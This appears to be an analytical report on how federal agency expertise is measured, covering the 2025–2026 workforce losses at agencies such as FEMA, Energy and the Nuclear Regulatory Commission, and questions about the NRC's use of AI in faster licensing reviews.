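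Managers may not want to admit that their own staff lack skills, so the survey relied on people's ratings of other agencies, particularly those they worked with most. The researchers used their own latent-variable model, which corrects for differences in how people use the rating scale and gives more weight to people with direct experience of the agency. The model produced estimates for 159 agencies. The Federal Reserve, the Council of Economic Advisers and the National Institutes of Health were among the highest, and the Bureau of Indian Affairs and the Transportation Security Administration were among the lowest.

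This is closer to a judgement of whether staff are competent than a payroll record is. An executive who has spent years reading another agency's analyses may well notice when they get worse. But Richardson and colleagues say their estimates are best suited to measuring perceptions, and they could not prove that the perceptions were accurate. Bednar points out that politics, recent events and turf wars can all affect what executives think of another agency. Reputation may also lag behind reality, so an agency could lose its best people and still be admired for some time.

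### The dispute over independent commissions

The two methods produce different answers to an old question about how to protect expertise. Congress put some regulators under commissions whose members serve fixed terms and are harder for the president to dismiss, partly in the hope that insulation from politics would attract experts and let them gain experience.

Devins and Lewis (2023), in *The Independent Agency Myth*, tested this with the 2014 survey and another from 2020. Across 15,163 ratings of agencies' workforces, they found no general advantage for independent agencies. Bednar (2025) made the same kind of comparison with the capacity scores and found a clear advantage. The table shows the average for each group. The survey and the score use different scales, so only comparisons along a row are meaningful.

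| | Executive agencies | Independent agencies | Major regulatory commissions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of executives, 2014 | −0.02 | −0.45 | 0.13 |
| Survey of executives, 2020 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Bednar's score, 1998–2021 | −0.07 | 0.41 | not given |

In the 2014 survey, independent agencies did significantly worse than executive agencies. The small, little-known independent agencies, which averaged −0.90, account for this difference. The major commissions, such as the SEC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, did not differ significantly from executive agencies in either year.

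The survey and Bednar's score disagree partly because the survey covers an agency's whole workforce, while the score covers only policymaking. Devins and Lewis note that a skilled lawyer may choose an agency because it goes to court, whatever its legal structure. An agency could have excellent litigators and mediocre rule-writers, or the reverse, and the survey would not separate the two.

The weights in Bednar's model probably matter as well. Many commissions are staffed largely by lawyers, economists and engineers and have no large field force, so they do well on all three indicators that drive the score. Federal executives give the SEC only a moderate rating, but it scores far above most executive agencies on Bednar's measure. The score shows that such agencies have educated, well-paid staff who are mostly in policy jobs, but the executives doubt that those staff are also better at policy.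 The two methods do agree on some agencies, rating the Federal Trade Commission high and the Transportation Security Administration low.

The methods also cover somewhat different agencies. Devins and Lewis's list of 42 includes the Federal Reserve and the Postal Service, which are missing from OPM's data. Bednar accepts that surveys may be better at capturing teamwork and management, which personnel records barely measure. It seems fair to conclude that independence is associated with a better-credentialled policy staff, and that nobody has shown it is associated with a more skilled workforce overall.

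Neither method is yet good at tracking one agency over time. The survey's response rate fell from 24 per cent in 2014 to 11 per cent in 2020, during the pandemic, and six of the lowest-rated independent agencies dropped out of the results. The apparent improvement from −0.45 to 0.30 is therefore at least partly due to a change in which agencies people rated.

### Dismissals, retirements and the score

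A hypothetical agency illustrates how Bednar's score would respond to a loss of staff. It has 200 employees, of whom 100 are in policymaking jobs. Twenty of the policymaking staff are newcomers with one year's service who earn $80,000, 70 have 15 years' service and earn $120,000, and ten have 30 years' service and earn $160,000. In each group, 80 per cent have a degree. The table shows how the indicators change if the agency dismisses the newcomers, if the ten people with 30 years' service retire, and if it replaces those retirees with more newcomers.

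| | At the start | 20 newcomers dismissed | 10 seniors retire | 10 seniors retire, 10 newcomers join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a college education | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mean salary | $116,000 | $125,000 | $111,100 | $108,000 |
| Share of staff in policymaking jobs | 50% | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| Mean service (years) | 13.7 | 16.9 | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| Number of policymaking staff | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
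| Likely effect on the score | None | Rises | Falls | Falls |

The capacity score rises after the dismissals, even though the agency has lost a fifth of its specialists, because mean salary goes up by about 0.4 of a standard deviation while the share of policymaking staff falls by only about 0.2. If the agency also dismissed newcomers in its other offices at the same rate, the policymaking share would stay at 50 per cent and the score would rise further. The education indicator could move either way, depending on whether the staff who left were more or less likely to have degrees than those who stayed.

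When senior staff retire, the score falls, as it should, but mainly because they were highly paid. The loss of their experience has very little effect on it. As in the earlier example of average tenure, the measure cannot distinguish a loss of knowledge from an ordinary change in the mix of staff. A general pay rise above inflation would raise the score again without restoring any of that knowledge.

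The Bureau of Land Management's loss would therefore be hard to find in these scores. It fell on long-serving people, whose years of service count for almost nothing in the model, and it happened at a headquarters that is only part of the bureau. Several other kinds of loss would also escape notice:

- If ten lawyers replaced ten nuclear engineers at the same pay, none of the five indicators would change.
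- The records exclude contractors, so the score does not show who did the analysis. An agency could keep its staff and hand their technical work to a contractor.
- Staff who stopped practising a skill because software had taken it over would keep their degrees, salaries and years of service.

Bednar's checks mostly compare agencies with one another rather than track decline within an agency. Many agencies' scores were so stable across the three administrations that Bednar could not test whether an agency finishes rules more slowly when its own score falls. An appendix analysis that does follow agencies over time found that scores fell slightly as the ratio of political appointees to career supervisors rose. It also implies that a typical agency's score rose by nearly 0.6, most of a standard deviation, between 1998 and 2021, although GAO had the federal workforce on its High-Risk List for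 most of those years. More graduates and higher real pay could explain the rise without any improvement in what staff could do.

### Later years and other tasks

The 2025 article still uses the scores for 1998 to 2021, which end before the large departures of 2025. There appears to be no later version, and no version for inspection or enforcement. Bednar warns against using the existing scores for those tasks but says others could adapt the method by choosing the relevant occupations and indicators.

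For inspectors, that would take a new list of jobs and a check on the assumption that capacity always rises with length of service. Bednar acknowledges the need for such a check for law enforcement, and the patent examiners who searched less thoroughly as they gained seniority suggest the assumption may not always hold. A useful version would count long-serving staff separately in each specialism, because an average could hide the departure of an agency's last few experts in one field. It would also need to be checked against a better outcome than speed, such as the share of known faults that inspectors find.

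## Counting the federal experts who left in 2025 and 2026

Bednar's scores end before 2025, when the Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce. Using OPM's records, *Science* magazine counted 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health who left that year. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group that studies the civil service, gives the same figure in *The Unraveling of Public Science*. According to The Daily Beast's report on the analysis, *US Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump*, those who left made up 14 per cent of all federal employees who held such doctorates at the end of 2024. At 14 agencies that do a lot of research, 11 people with these degrees left for every one hired.

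### Gross and net losses

The figure of 10,109 counts departures without subtracting new hires. The Daily Beast reports a net loss of 4,224, but only for the 14 research agencies. At 11 departures per hire, that net loss means about 4,600 departures and 420 hires. More than half of the 10,109 must therefore have worked elsewhere in government, and the net figure does not show whether anyone replaced them.

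Scientists with doctorates apparently left at about the same rate as other staff. The 14 per cent loss implies that the government had about 72,000 employees with these doctorates, roughly 3 per cent of its civilian workforce, and they accounted for 3 per cent of all departures. Their departure rate was still far above normal, since each of the 14 agencies lost many more of them in 2025 than in 2024.

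The ratio of departures to hires varied much more between agencies. The table uses figures for all employees from the June edition of GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), which covers the 22 large agencies that supplied data for the whole of 2025.

| | Staff, December 2024 | Staff, January 2026 | Change | Departures | Hires | Departures per hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 1,719 | 1,161 | −32.5% | 621 | 41 | 15.1 |
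| Labor | 14,504 | 11,155 | −23.1% | 3,679 | 285 | 12.9 |
| NASA | 17,999 | 14,267 | −20.7% | 4,646 | 412 | 11.3 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 16,990 | 12,956 | −23.7% | 4,463 | 429 | 10.4 |
| Energy | 17,607 | 12,431 | −29.4% | 5,038 | 512 | 9.8 |
| Health and Human Services | 93,035 | 74,795 | −19.6% | 21,438 | 2,884 | 7.4 |
| Agriculture | 91,047 | 74,956 | −17.7% | 26,160 | 6,203 | 4.2 |
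| Interior | 64,082 | 54,515 | −14.9% | 17,432 | 9,136 | 1.9 |
| Homeland Security | 231,337 | 229,342 | −0.9% | 27,934 | 25,728 | 1.1 |
| All 22 agencies | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | −11.3% | 377,722 | 127,360 | 3.0 |

At NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department, the ratio of departures to hires for all staff is close to the 11 to one that *Science* found for staff with doctorates. This suggests that the hiring freeze, which began in January 2025, kept out both scientists and other staff. Homeland Security replaced most of the staff it lost because the freeze exempted jobs in immigration enforcement, national security and public safety.

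The ratio of departures to hires can also be worse among an agency's specialists than across its whole staff. Between late June 2025 and early January 2026, the Agriculture Department lost 4,898 people from its professional occupations, which include scientists, engineers and veterinarians, and hired 90 into them. Nearly three-quarters of its hires in that period were technical support staff. Akram (2026), in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left*, argues that who was not replaced matters more than how many left, and the Agriculture figures support this.

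### Temporary staff and people without doctorates

GAO counts temporary employees as departures when their appointments end. In the last quarter of 2025, about half of the Agriculture Department's 3,260 departures were of temporary or similar staff. Temporary hiring also makes the measured loss depend on the starting month. The Interior Department had nearly 4,000 more employees in June 2025 than in December 2024, probably because of summer hiring. Its workforce shrank by 20 per cent between June and January 2026, but by 15 per cent if measured from December 2024.

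The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, borrows academics for a few years at a time to help choose which projects to fund. If it had 100 of them on two-year terms, about 50 would leave in an ordinary year and about 50 would replace them. Counting only the exits would make a normal year look like a serious loss. During a hiring freeze, the damage comes from the missing arrivals, so the net change in staff is more informative. Even that can be incomplete, because some of these academics stay on their university's payroll and may not appear in federal personnel records.

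Counting doctorates also gives a chemist in their first year on the job the same weight as a division head who last reviewed a study ten years ago. It leaves out experienced people who never needed the degree. For example, "facility representatives" monitor safety in person at the Energy Department's nuclear cleanup sites, usually without a doctorate. Government Executive (2026) reports that 44 per cent of these posts are vacant, including all those at the Carlsbad office in New Mexico, and that Los Alamos has one representative left.

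### OPM's new data site

Until recently, outsiders followed the federal workforce through OPM's FedScope website, which OPM admitted was not updated promptly. In January 2026 OPM launched a replacement, Federal Workforce Data, which uses the same personnel database as Bednar's score. Agencies must send in their records by the fifth working day after each month ends, and OPM publishes them early in the month after that. The number of toxicologists at an agency, for example, is now available within a couple of months. Users can filter the figures, download detailed files and, since May, build their own tables. The site also lists missing files and the results of quality checks.

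Even so, the records were slow to show the losses of 2025 because many employees left through the "deferred resignation" programme. They agreed to resign or retire by 30 September, or in some cases by the end of the year, and went on paid leave until then, so they still counted as staff for months after they stopped working. The February edition of GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) shows that agencies had approved 143,904 people for the programme by the end of June 2025, but only 593 of them had formally left. About 129,000 had left by early January 2026.

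NASA's headcount in June 2025 was only three below its level in December. In February 2026, *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) used OPM's data to put NASA's loss at 12 per cent. Adding one more month of data doubled that to 24 per cent, and 95 per cent of the additional leavers had taken deferred resignation. GAO, using NASA's own figures for 10 January, got 21 per cent. The different dates may explain why these three figures differ, but it is harder to see why Zhang found a loss of 15 per cent at the Energy Department when GAO found 29 per cent. GAO warns that its numbers may not match OPM's because the two used different periods and methods.

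Approvals for deferred resignation would have shown the loss earlier than headcount did. By June 2025 the Energy Department had approved deferred resignation for about a quarter of its workforce, but its headcount had fallen by only 12 per cent. GAO published the approvals only in February 2026, by which time nearly all of those people had left.

The records also have gaps where expertise is easy to lose. GAO withholds the count for any group of ten or fewer employees to protect privacy, so the departure of an agency's last few specialists in a field could appear in its tables only as an asterisk. OPM also redacts some records. Zhang found that the Energy Department had 116 physical scientists with less than a year's service in 2024 and apparently just 12 in 2025, but OPM had withheld the length of service of more than 200 others.

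The counts also differ in whom they cover. GAO counted 6,331 people who lost their jobs in formal layoffs in 2025. The Partnership for Public Service's figure for science agencies implies about 10,500 across the government. Most of the difference probably comes from the US Agency for International Development, which gave GAO no data for the full year and shrank from 4,895 employees to 258. Like OPM's records, GAO's counts leave out contractors.

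### The missing employee survey

Personnel records can't show whether the remaining staff think their office still has the skills it needs. OPM asked about this in its annual Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, and Bednar used the answers to check the capacity score. OPM did not run the survey in 2025, the year when the workforce changed most.

The Partnership for Public Service then ran its own survey. An outside group cannot draw a random sample from the government's staff list, so it has to rely on employees who hear about the survey and choose to respond. Employees who are angry about the cuts may be more likely to respond. A private survey can collect useful accounts of what has gone wrong, but comparing its percentages with OPM's earlier results would be risky.

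### Losing senior leaders and losing newcomers

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster relief and oversees rebuilding grants, lost senior executives at more than three times the rate of its workforce as a whole. According to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026), 58 members of its Senior Executive Service, the top rank of mostly career managers, left between 20 January 2025 and 10 January 2026. FEMA normally had 95 to 100 of these executives, and just under 13 a year had left over the previous three years. About 17 per cent of the whole workforce left in fiscal year 2025.

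When senior people leave, the effects can appear quickly. Officials in several FEMA regions said that many leaders were now in acting roles and had less experience. Officials in one region expected large disasters to be harder to handle, but officials in another said that they had not lost much leadership.

The loss of new staff is easier to overlook. During 2025, the number of employees who had not yet served long enough for a permanent appointment fell by 44 per cent at the Agriculture Department, from 23,691 to 13,186, and by 41 per cent at the Commerce Department. These figures overstate departures, because some of these employees became permanent. In the second half of the year, the group at the Agriculture Department shrank by 7,883, but departures exceeded hires by only about 4,800. The rest had probably become permanent.

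A newcomer contributes less to this year's reviews than a veteran does, but some of these jobs take years to learn. The Spokesman-Review reports that at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, an employee may still count as a new hire after two to five years, and a federal project director can need up to ten years to qualify. An agency that loses its trainees may not notice a shortage of qualified directors until the mid-2030s. If it loses its senior staff at the same time, it may have nobody left to train new employees when hiring resumes.

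GAO counted 6,697 dismissals of probationary employees at the 22 agencies. These dismissals drew most of the public attention but made up less than 2 per cent of departures, while resignations and retirements made up 83 per cent. Even a small number of dismissals can remove scarce skills. FEMA dismissed 159 probationary employees, including engineers and historic preservation specialists, and its officials said that some had held hard-to-fill posts.

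### Whether agencies assessed the loss

GAO found that FEMA did not base its staff reductions or later policy changes on an analysis of the workforce it had or would need. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees FEMA, did not aim the resignation offers at areas where FEMA could spare people. In early 2026 FEMA let the contracts of 152 temporary disaster workers lapse, and GAO found no evidence that anyone had first considered how this would affect disaster response. When the department asked for a staffing plan, FEMA's offices recommended keeping about 23,000 people. According to court filings, the plan FEMA submitted proposed keeping 11,383.

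FEMA also lost some of its ability to measure the problem. In 2025 it suspended its targets for the number of staff needed in each disaster role. It also changed how it collected the data, so GAO could not compare staffing gaps in 2025 and 2026 with earlier ones. Officials told GAO that they had delayed planning while waiting for a presidential review council to report, and described themselves as "wandering around in the dark". The department has accepted GAO's recommendation to analyse the workforce, but says FEMA will not start until it has a Senate-confirmed administrator.

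The Agriculture Department is moving thousands of employees out of the Washington area. In August 2026, *USDA hasn't looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations* (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026) reported that the department had not examined how many people it would lose and had played down the effect, although its internal data showed that it was preparing for significant turnover. The department could have made a rough estimate from the Bureau of Land Management's 2019 move, which showed how many experienced staff might refuse to go.

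The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. Its federal employees oversee about 70,000 contractor staff, so their job depends heavily on being able to judge other people's work. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* reports that the agency began rebuilding its workforce in 2024 but halted workforce planning and limited hiring after presidential directives in early 2025. Its staff fell from 1,991 to 1,755.

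In this case, officials did say that staff losses had forced them to scale back some federal oversight, including of the security of nuclear materials, according to *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a summary of the full GAO report on the blog Bureaucracy Times. At one field office, the number of staff overseeing security had fallen by about 40 per cent. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, also reported the finding. It shows that the NNSA has lost capacity and is doing less oversight, but not that the remaining security staff are worse at recognising a weakness.

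The Energy Department's nuclear cleanup office could reduce its vacancy rate without hiring anyone, by lowering its staffing target. In 2023 the office said it needed 1,515 employees. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) used that figure to calculate a vacancy rate of 45 per cent at the end of fiscal year 2025, when the office had 856 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO* (2026), the office now proposes a staffing level of 950, which would put the vacancy rate at about 10 per cent with the same 856 people. Officials told GAO in March 2026 that they had no plans to reduce the office's work to match.

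The share of the office's staff who will be eligible to retire by 2030, another warning sign, has fallen from 44 per cent to 35 per cent, probably because many of the people closest to retirement have already left.

### The case for the cuts, and rehiring

The administration presented the cuts as a way to make government more efficient. Executive Order 14210, issued in February 2025 to eliminate waste and bloat, limited agencies to one hire for every four departures, with some exemptions. A later order required annual staffing plans to direct hiring to the areas of highest need and the president's priorities. The White House did not respond when Government Executive (2026) asked for comment on the losses at science agencies. An NNSA spokesperson said in USA Today's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries* that the agency's reductions "remain manageable".

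Some evidence supports the view that agencies shed overhead. Zhang found that science agencies lost the most people in administration and in programme management and analysis, although they also lost thousands across engineering, health and the physical sciences. But most of the employees who left chose to go, so the cuts were a poor way to remove only the people an agency could spare. Paying people not to work was also expensive. GAO's *DOE Workforce*, published in November 2026, puts the Energy Department's spending on paid leave for deferred resignations at no less than $235 million in 2025.

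Several agencies have since begun to rebuild. The nuclear cleanup office has permission to hire 174 people in fiscal year 2026. *NNSA Williams* (Salem, 2026) reported in April that the NNSA plans to hire about 100, which would make up less than half of the drop in its workforce. FEMA partly lifted its hiring freeze in May and began offering new appointments to the workers whose contracts it had let lapse in January. Between October 2025 and mid-May 2026, 134 people joined FEMA and 2,545 left.

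The number of former employees among hires across government is unknown because GAO says it cannot separate them from other recruits in its data. Some probationary staff were dismissed and reinstated several times, according to Zhang, and a few did not return to work until December 2025. Separating returning employees from new ones matters for measuring expertise because a returning engineer may need only a few weeks to catch up, while a new one at Hanford could need years.

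### The skill of those who stayed

The number of departures does not measure how well the remaining staff do their work. Suppose an office has ten reviewers, five who catch 80 per cent of the faults planted in a test and five who catch 40 per cent, for an average of 60 per cent. The average would fall to 47 per cent if four of the stronger reviewers left, but rise to 73 per cent if four of the weaker ones did. OPM's data would show a 40 per cent loss of staff in both cases, and if the two groups had similar degrees and lengths of service, the records would give no other way to tell the cases apart.

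Voluntary offers appeal to people who can easily find another job, who may be among the most able, and to people near retirement, who often know the most about an agency's past decisions. They also appeal to people who had already lost interest in the work, and it is hard to guess which of these groups accepts most often.

The NNSA hopes that technology, including AI, will help it manage with fewer people. According to Bureaucracy Times, NNSA officials told GAO that limited staff expertise and restrictions on using AI in classified settings constrain how much technology can help. At the nuclear cleanup office, 14 nuclear engineers left in 2025 and 19 remained at the end of the fiscal year. A known-answer test would be needed to show whether those 19 can still recognise an unsound safety analysis from a contractor or a piece of software.

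## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: departures, AI and faster reviews

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has lost many of its senior staff since the start of 2025. It has also begun to use AI in its licensing work, and officials report that reviews are getting faster. The agency started with a high rank in Bednar's capacity scores. It expects much more work as companies apply to build new kinds of reactor. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress pressed the NRC to license reactors faster. President Trump did the same in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, which calls for a decision on a new reactor within 18 months.

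### Who left

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lost 510 permanent employees and added 59 between 1 January 2025 and 19 April 2026, according to figures its head of personnel, Jennifer Golder, presented at the agency's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026). Commissioner Bradley Crowell cited the figures to a Senate committee eight days later, on 13 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The departures exclude the Inspector General's office and include 112 people who took deferred resignation. Of those who left, 67 per cent retired.

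Golder said that about 7 per cent of staff leave in a typical year, and that the rate had reached 10 per cent only four or five times in 20 years. The NRC had 2,885 employees in January 2025, so 510 departures in just under 16 months works out at nearly 14 per cent a year, about twice the usual rate. The net loss of 451 people was more than double the agency's growth of 199 over the previous three years. Commissioner Matthew Marzano described the workforce as the smallest in well over a decade.

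As at NASA, deferred resignation meant that departures appeared in the figures late. Golder explained that most of the 112 left the payroll at the beginning of January 2026, so they were counted in that year's losses although they had already been on paid leave. The chart at the briefing showed 182 departures early in 2026, and a reader might have concluded that staff were leaving faster.

The NRC's *August Senate EPW Request*, a 2025 set of written answers to senators, includes a table that lists, by office, the post of every employee on deferred resignation leave.

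| Office | Posts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Four regional offices, which inspect plants | 35 | Seven senior resident inspectors, three senior reactor inspectors, five branch chiefs |
| Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which reviews reactor applications | 24 | Five senior project managers, four reactor operations engineers, two civil engineers |
| Nuclear materials | 17 | Senior groundwater hydrologist, senior risk analyst |
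| Nuclear Regulatory Research | 10 | Senior geotechnical engineer, advanced reactor engineer |
| Security and incident response, enforcement, investigations | 5 | Two nuclear systems engineers |
| Administration, personnel, finance, IT and legal | 21 | General counsel, five senior IT specialists |

Of the 112 posts, 51 had "senior" in the title, and another 15 belonged to branch chiefs, directors and other managers. Six of the seven senior resident inspectors who left, each of whom worked full-time at a nuclear plant, came from the region based in Atlanta. Of the two geotechnical engineers who left, who assess whether the ground under a plant is stable, one came from the licensing office and one from the research office. The licensing office relies on the research office as a backup, so losing one from each is worse than the small number suggests. How much worse depends on how many geotechnical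 engineers remain, and the list covers only those who left.

Senators also asked how many applications for deferred resignation the agency had refused because the applicant's work was critical. The NRC replied that all employees were eligible. It covered most of the departing employees' duties by passing them to colleagues, moving people to higher-priority work and dropping several low-priority tasks.

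New hires did not closely match the losses. Between the start of the hiring freeze and the end of July 2025, the agency hired 56 people, including its chairman and some staff in temporary posts. Eight joined the personnel office and six joined the office that reviews reactor applications, one of them as an administrative assistant. The new staff included electrical, mechanical and materials engineers, but no geotechnical engineer, hydrologist or risk analyst, although the agency advertised for a senior risk analyst that July.

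By late April 2026 the NRC had 56 more permanent employees due to start, some of them returning to the agency. They include 30 people due to join an 18-month apprenticeship for graduates in July. The apprenticeship's three earlier intakes produced 71 graduates in total. About 340 people retired in the 16 months that Golder described, so even the largest intake so far replaces only a small part of that loss, and the apprentices are beginners.

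### GAO's September 2026 report

GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published on 28 September 2026, examines whether the NRC knows what staff it needs and is using its powers to get them. GAO found a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The similarity to Crowell's figure of 510 is a coincidence, because that figure covers a shorter period and does not subtract new hires. NRC officials and most of the outside parties GAO interviewed said that attrition and competition from industry had affected the workforce more in recent years.

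The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly, set pay more flexibly, and award bonuses for hiring and performance. In two years the agency had used only the bonus power, paying 18 people a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses, or about $18,600 each. When asked about the Act in 2025, the NRC told senators that it had made 27 direct hires since October 2024. It probably made them under an older power, though it did not specify which one.

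Officials gave GAO two main reasons for the delay. The NRC had only recently finished a reorganisation, which took effect in June 2026, and it wanted to complete a workforce inventory first. The inventory depends on a new planning tool meant to identify the current workforce, project critical staffing needs and forecast the agency's performance. GAO found that the NRC had postponed the tool several times and now expected to finish it between October and December 2026, the first quarter of fiscal year 2027.

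Waiting makes some sense, because an agency that raises pay before it knows which skills are short may spend the money on the wrong people. But staff were leaving before the tool could record their skills, just when the agency most needed to know who could take over from whom. At the May briefing, Executive Director Mike King said that the agency had done no detailed succession planning for about 18 months because of the staff reductions and the reorganisation.

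GAO also found that the NRC had a plan for using the new powers but no metrics for judging whether they helped it hire and keep staff. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) had already reported that the NRC offered incentives for hard-to-fill jobs without evaluating whether they prevented staffing gaps. In a June 2026 letter, GAO listed the licensing of advanced reactors among three areas needing prompt attention, so that the NRC would have enough knowledgeable staff for its reviews. The September report recommends that the NRC deal with the unused hiring powers and the unfinished planning tool.

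If the NRC did everything GAO asked, it would know more about its vacancies and whether bonuses persuade people to stay, but not necessarily whether its reviewers were getting worse at finding mistakes. GAO's evidence consists of headcounts, interviews and the state of the agency's plans, which is appropriate for an audit of workforce planning but of little use for judging the quality of a safety review.

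### What the agency records about skills

According to Golder, NRC planners estimate the skills the agency needs by projecting its present workload and workforce into the future and identifying the gaps, allowing for attrition and retirement eligibility. A system called NEXUS, probably the tool whose delays GAO described, is supposed to supply the details. Employees enter their specialties, qualifications and career history, which lets managers see where they have too many people or too few.

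Golder said that two years earlier the NRC could not tell, across the whole organisation, who had completed a given technical qualification programme. It has since brought the records together and catalogued more than 80 programmes. Because it started late, it has a poor baseline for measuring lost expertise. It can probably reconstruct which qualifications the 510 leavers held, but it can no longer ask them what else they knew.

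Other changes will make the records harder to compare over time. The NRC has stopped classifying posts as technical by default when the work does not require it, so that more employees can apply for them, which may help the agency keep good people. As a result, the number of staff in technical occupations could fall without any loss of engineers, or stay the same for reasons unrelated to skill. This could distort Bednar's score, which sorts staff by occupation.

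The agency does test its staff in one respect. Employees can skip any of 29 technical courses, and all eight mandatory refresher courses, by passing an exam. A computer picks the questions at random from the same bank as the full course exam. In one year, staff skipped nearly 7,000 refresher courses this way, saving about half an hour each time. That adds up to around 3,500 hours, less than two people work in a year.

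These exams are the closest thing in the briefing to a direct test of skill. If the NRC kept the scores and the questions stayed comparable, it could see whether knowledge of subjects such as reactor systems was declining across the agency. But an engineer can know the textbook answer about heat transfer and still miss that an applicant has used a formula outside its valid range. A reviewer has to work out where in a thousand-page application the problem might be, without an exam question to identify the subject.

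### AI and the length of reviews

In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer, said that AI was shortening licensing reviews. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that the reduction was a matter of months. The agency was still testing how far automated tools could improve its regulatory work.

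Software can take months off the calendar time of a review in very different ways. Suppose an engineer spends three weeks searching old licensing files for a similar case. Software that finds it in a minute saves those weeks, and the engineer still makes the same judgements as before. Software that drafts the safety evaluation changes the job more, because the engineer edits an argument instead of constructing one. If the software also selects which parts of the application need attention, it replaces the skill that separates an experienced reviewer from a new one. All three might save the same amount of time, but the engineer loses far more practice in the third case than in the first.

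It would therefore help to know how the time saved divides among searching, drafting and analysis. Elapsed time also includes the weeks the agency spends waiting for an applicant to answer questions. A review that took 24 months and now takes 18 might involve a quarter fewer hours of engineering work, or the same number of hours with less waiting.

A change in how the NRC counts hiring time made its improvement look larger than it was. Slides that the NRC prepared for a June 2025 briefing put the average time to hire at 137 days in 2024. In May 2026 officials reported 53 days, which two commissioners called amazing. Commissioner David Wright then asked whether the figure included background checks, as earlier figures had. It did not, because the new count stops once a candidate has an offer. Hiring took 100 days from start to finish, compared with about 130 before the freeze, which is a real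 but much smaller improvement. To judge claims about faster licensing, readers likewise need to know when the count starts and stops and whether the reviews being compared have the same scope.

The agency's existing review guidance makes a human engineer responsible for checking the work but does not measure how well the engineer does so. An engineer who reads an AI draft carefully and one who approves it after a glance could both sign the same evaluation.

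The workforce data officials presented in May 2026 covered departures, hiring times, qualifications, exams and the reasons people gave for leaving. The officials did not mention AI, or any test of how well reviewers work without it. This is a serious gap, because the staff and the tools are changing at the same time. If reviewers who started in 2026 find fewer faults in 2029 than their predecessors did, the cause could be a lack of mentors, too much reliance on software, or less time. The NRC can distinguish between these explanations only if it begins testing before most of its reviewers have got used to the tools.

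### Analysis done outside the agency

Executive Order 14300 also requires the NRC to create a faster approval route for reactor designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested and found to work safely. For these designs, the agency must focus on risks from the new commercial use rather than reopen those that either department has already addressed.

The case for this is strong in some respects, because measurements from a reactor that has run are usually better evidence than a calculation, and having two agencies repeat the same work is expensive. But the NRC would be relying partly on the Energy Department, which has lost many of its own staff. Someone at the NRC must also decide where the earlier evidence stops applying. A test reactor that ran for a year at low power on a remote site doesn't show how the fuel would behave after six years at full power, or how quickly people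 nearby could evacuate. Recognising that limit requires the ability to judge the evidence, even if the NRC engineer never repeats the original analysis.

The Energy Department's national laboratories are another source of outside analysis. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, develops the NRC's MELCOR computer code, which simulates severe reactor accidents. Using laboratories this way is normal for a nuclear regulator, and international standards permit it as long as the regulator keeps enough competence to judge the results.

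The NRC could fairly easily track its in-house share, the proportion of review hours worked by its own staff. It charges applicants for its staff's hours and its contractors' costs, and one of its status reports on licensing already has a section on the fees it bills. But those records would not show the most important change, which is the NRC accepting the Energy Department's analysis in place of its own. Suppose that a review used to take 20,000 hours, of which NRC staff worked 16,000 and a national laboratory 4,000, so the in-house share was 80 per cent. The NRC then accepts the Energy Department's conclusions on half of the safety case. Its staff now work 8,000 hours and the laboratory 2,000, so the share in the billing records is still 80 per cent. Counting the 10,000 hours of analysis that the Energy Department did instead, the NRC's share has fallen to 40 per cent. A useful measure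 would have to begin with the list of safety questions in an application and record who answered each one.

### The dispute over faster reviews

Supporters of the changes at the NRC can make a reasonable argument. The agency had more staff in January 2025 than in any of the previous three Januaries, and nobody has shown that the additional people improved its reviews. Staff then left in large numbers, and reviews got faster. If the agency was spending time on minor questions, losing staff may have forced it to concentrate on the important ones. The opening statement at a May 2026 hearing credited the chairman with ensuring that the agency reviewed and approved licences efficiently (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, 2026). GAO did not test whether keeping more people would have improved the reviews, so its findings cannot refute this argument.

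The argument refutes the simple prediction that losing about a sixth of the workforce would quickly slow licensing. It gives much less support to the idea that the NRC did not need the people who left.

Reviews take a long time, so those that ended in the first half of 2026 drew on work by people who have since left. A senior geotechnical engineer might have settled the difficult questions about a site in 2024, leaving colleagues to finish the paperwork. Reviews that begin in 2026 will be the first the smaller workforce conducts from start to finish.

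The NRC also moved people from lower-priority tasks to higher-priority ones, so licensing could have become faster at the expense of other work. If inspectors spent fewer hours at operating plants, for example, the reduction would not appear in the licensing figures. In exit surveys, departing staff gave stress as one of their three main reasons for leaving, along with pay and limits on working from home. This suggests that some of the speed may come from people working harder than they are willing to for long.

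AI was one of many changes at the NRC. The Inspector General's report on the agency's main challenges for fiscal year 2026 lists others, including faster environmental reviews, changes to inspection and measures to make licensing more efficient. The first challenge in the report is to carry out these reforms while protecting the integrity of regulation. Because so many changes happened in the same 18 months, nobody can tell from the average length of a review how much of the time saved was due to AI or to the departures.

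None of this shows that quality has fallen. Reviews would get faster if the regulator had cut out waste, but also if it had begun to miss problems.

### Evidence on the quality of reviews

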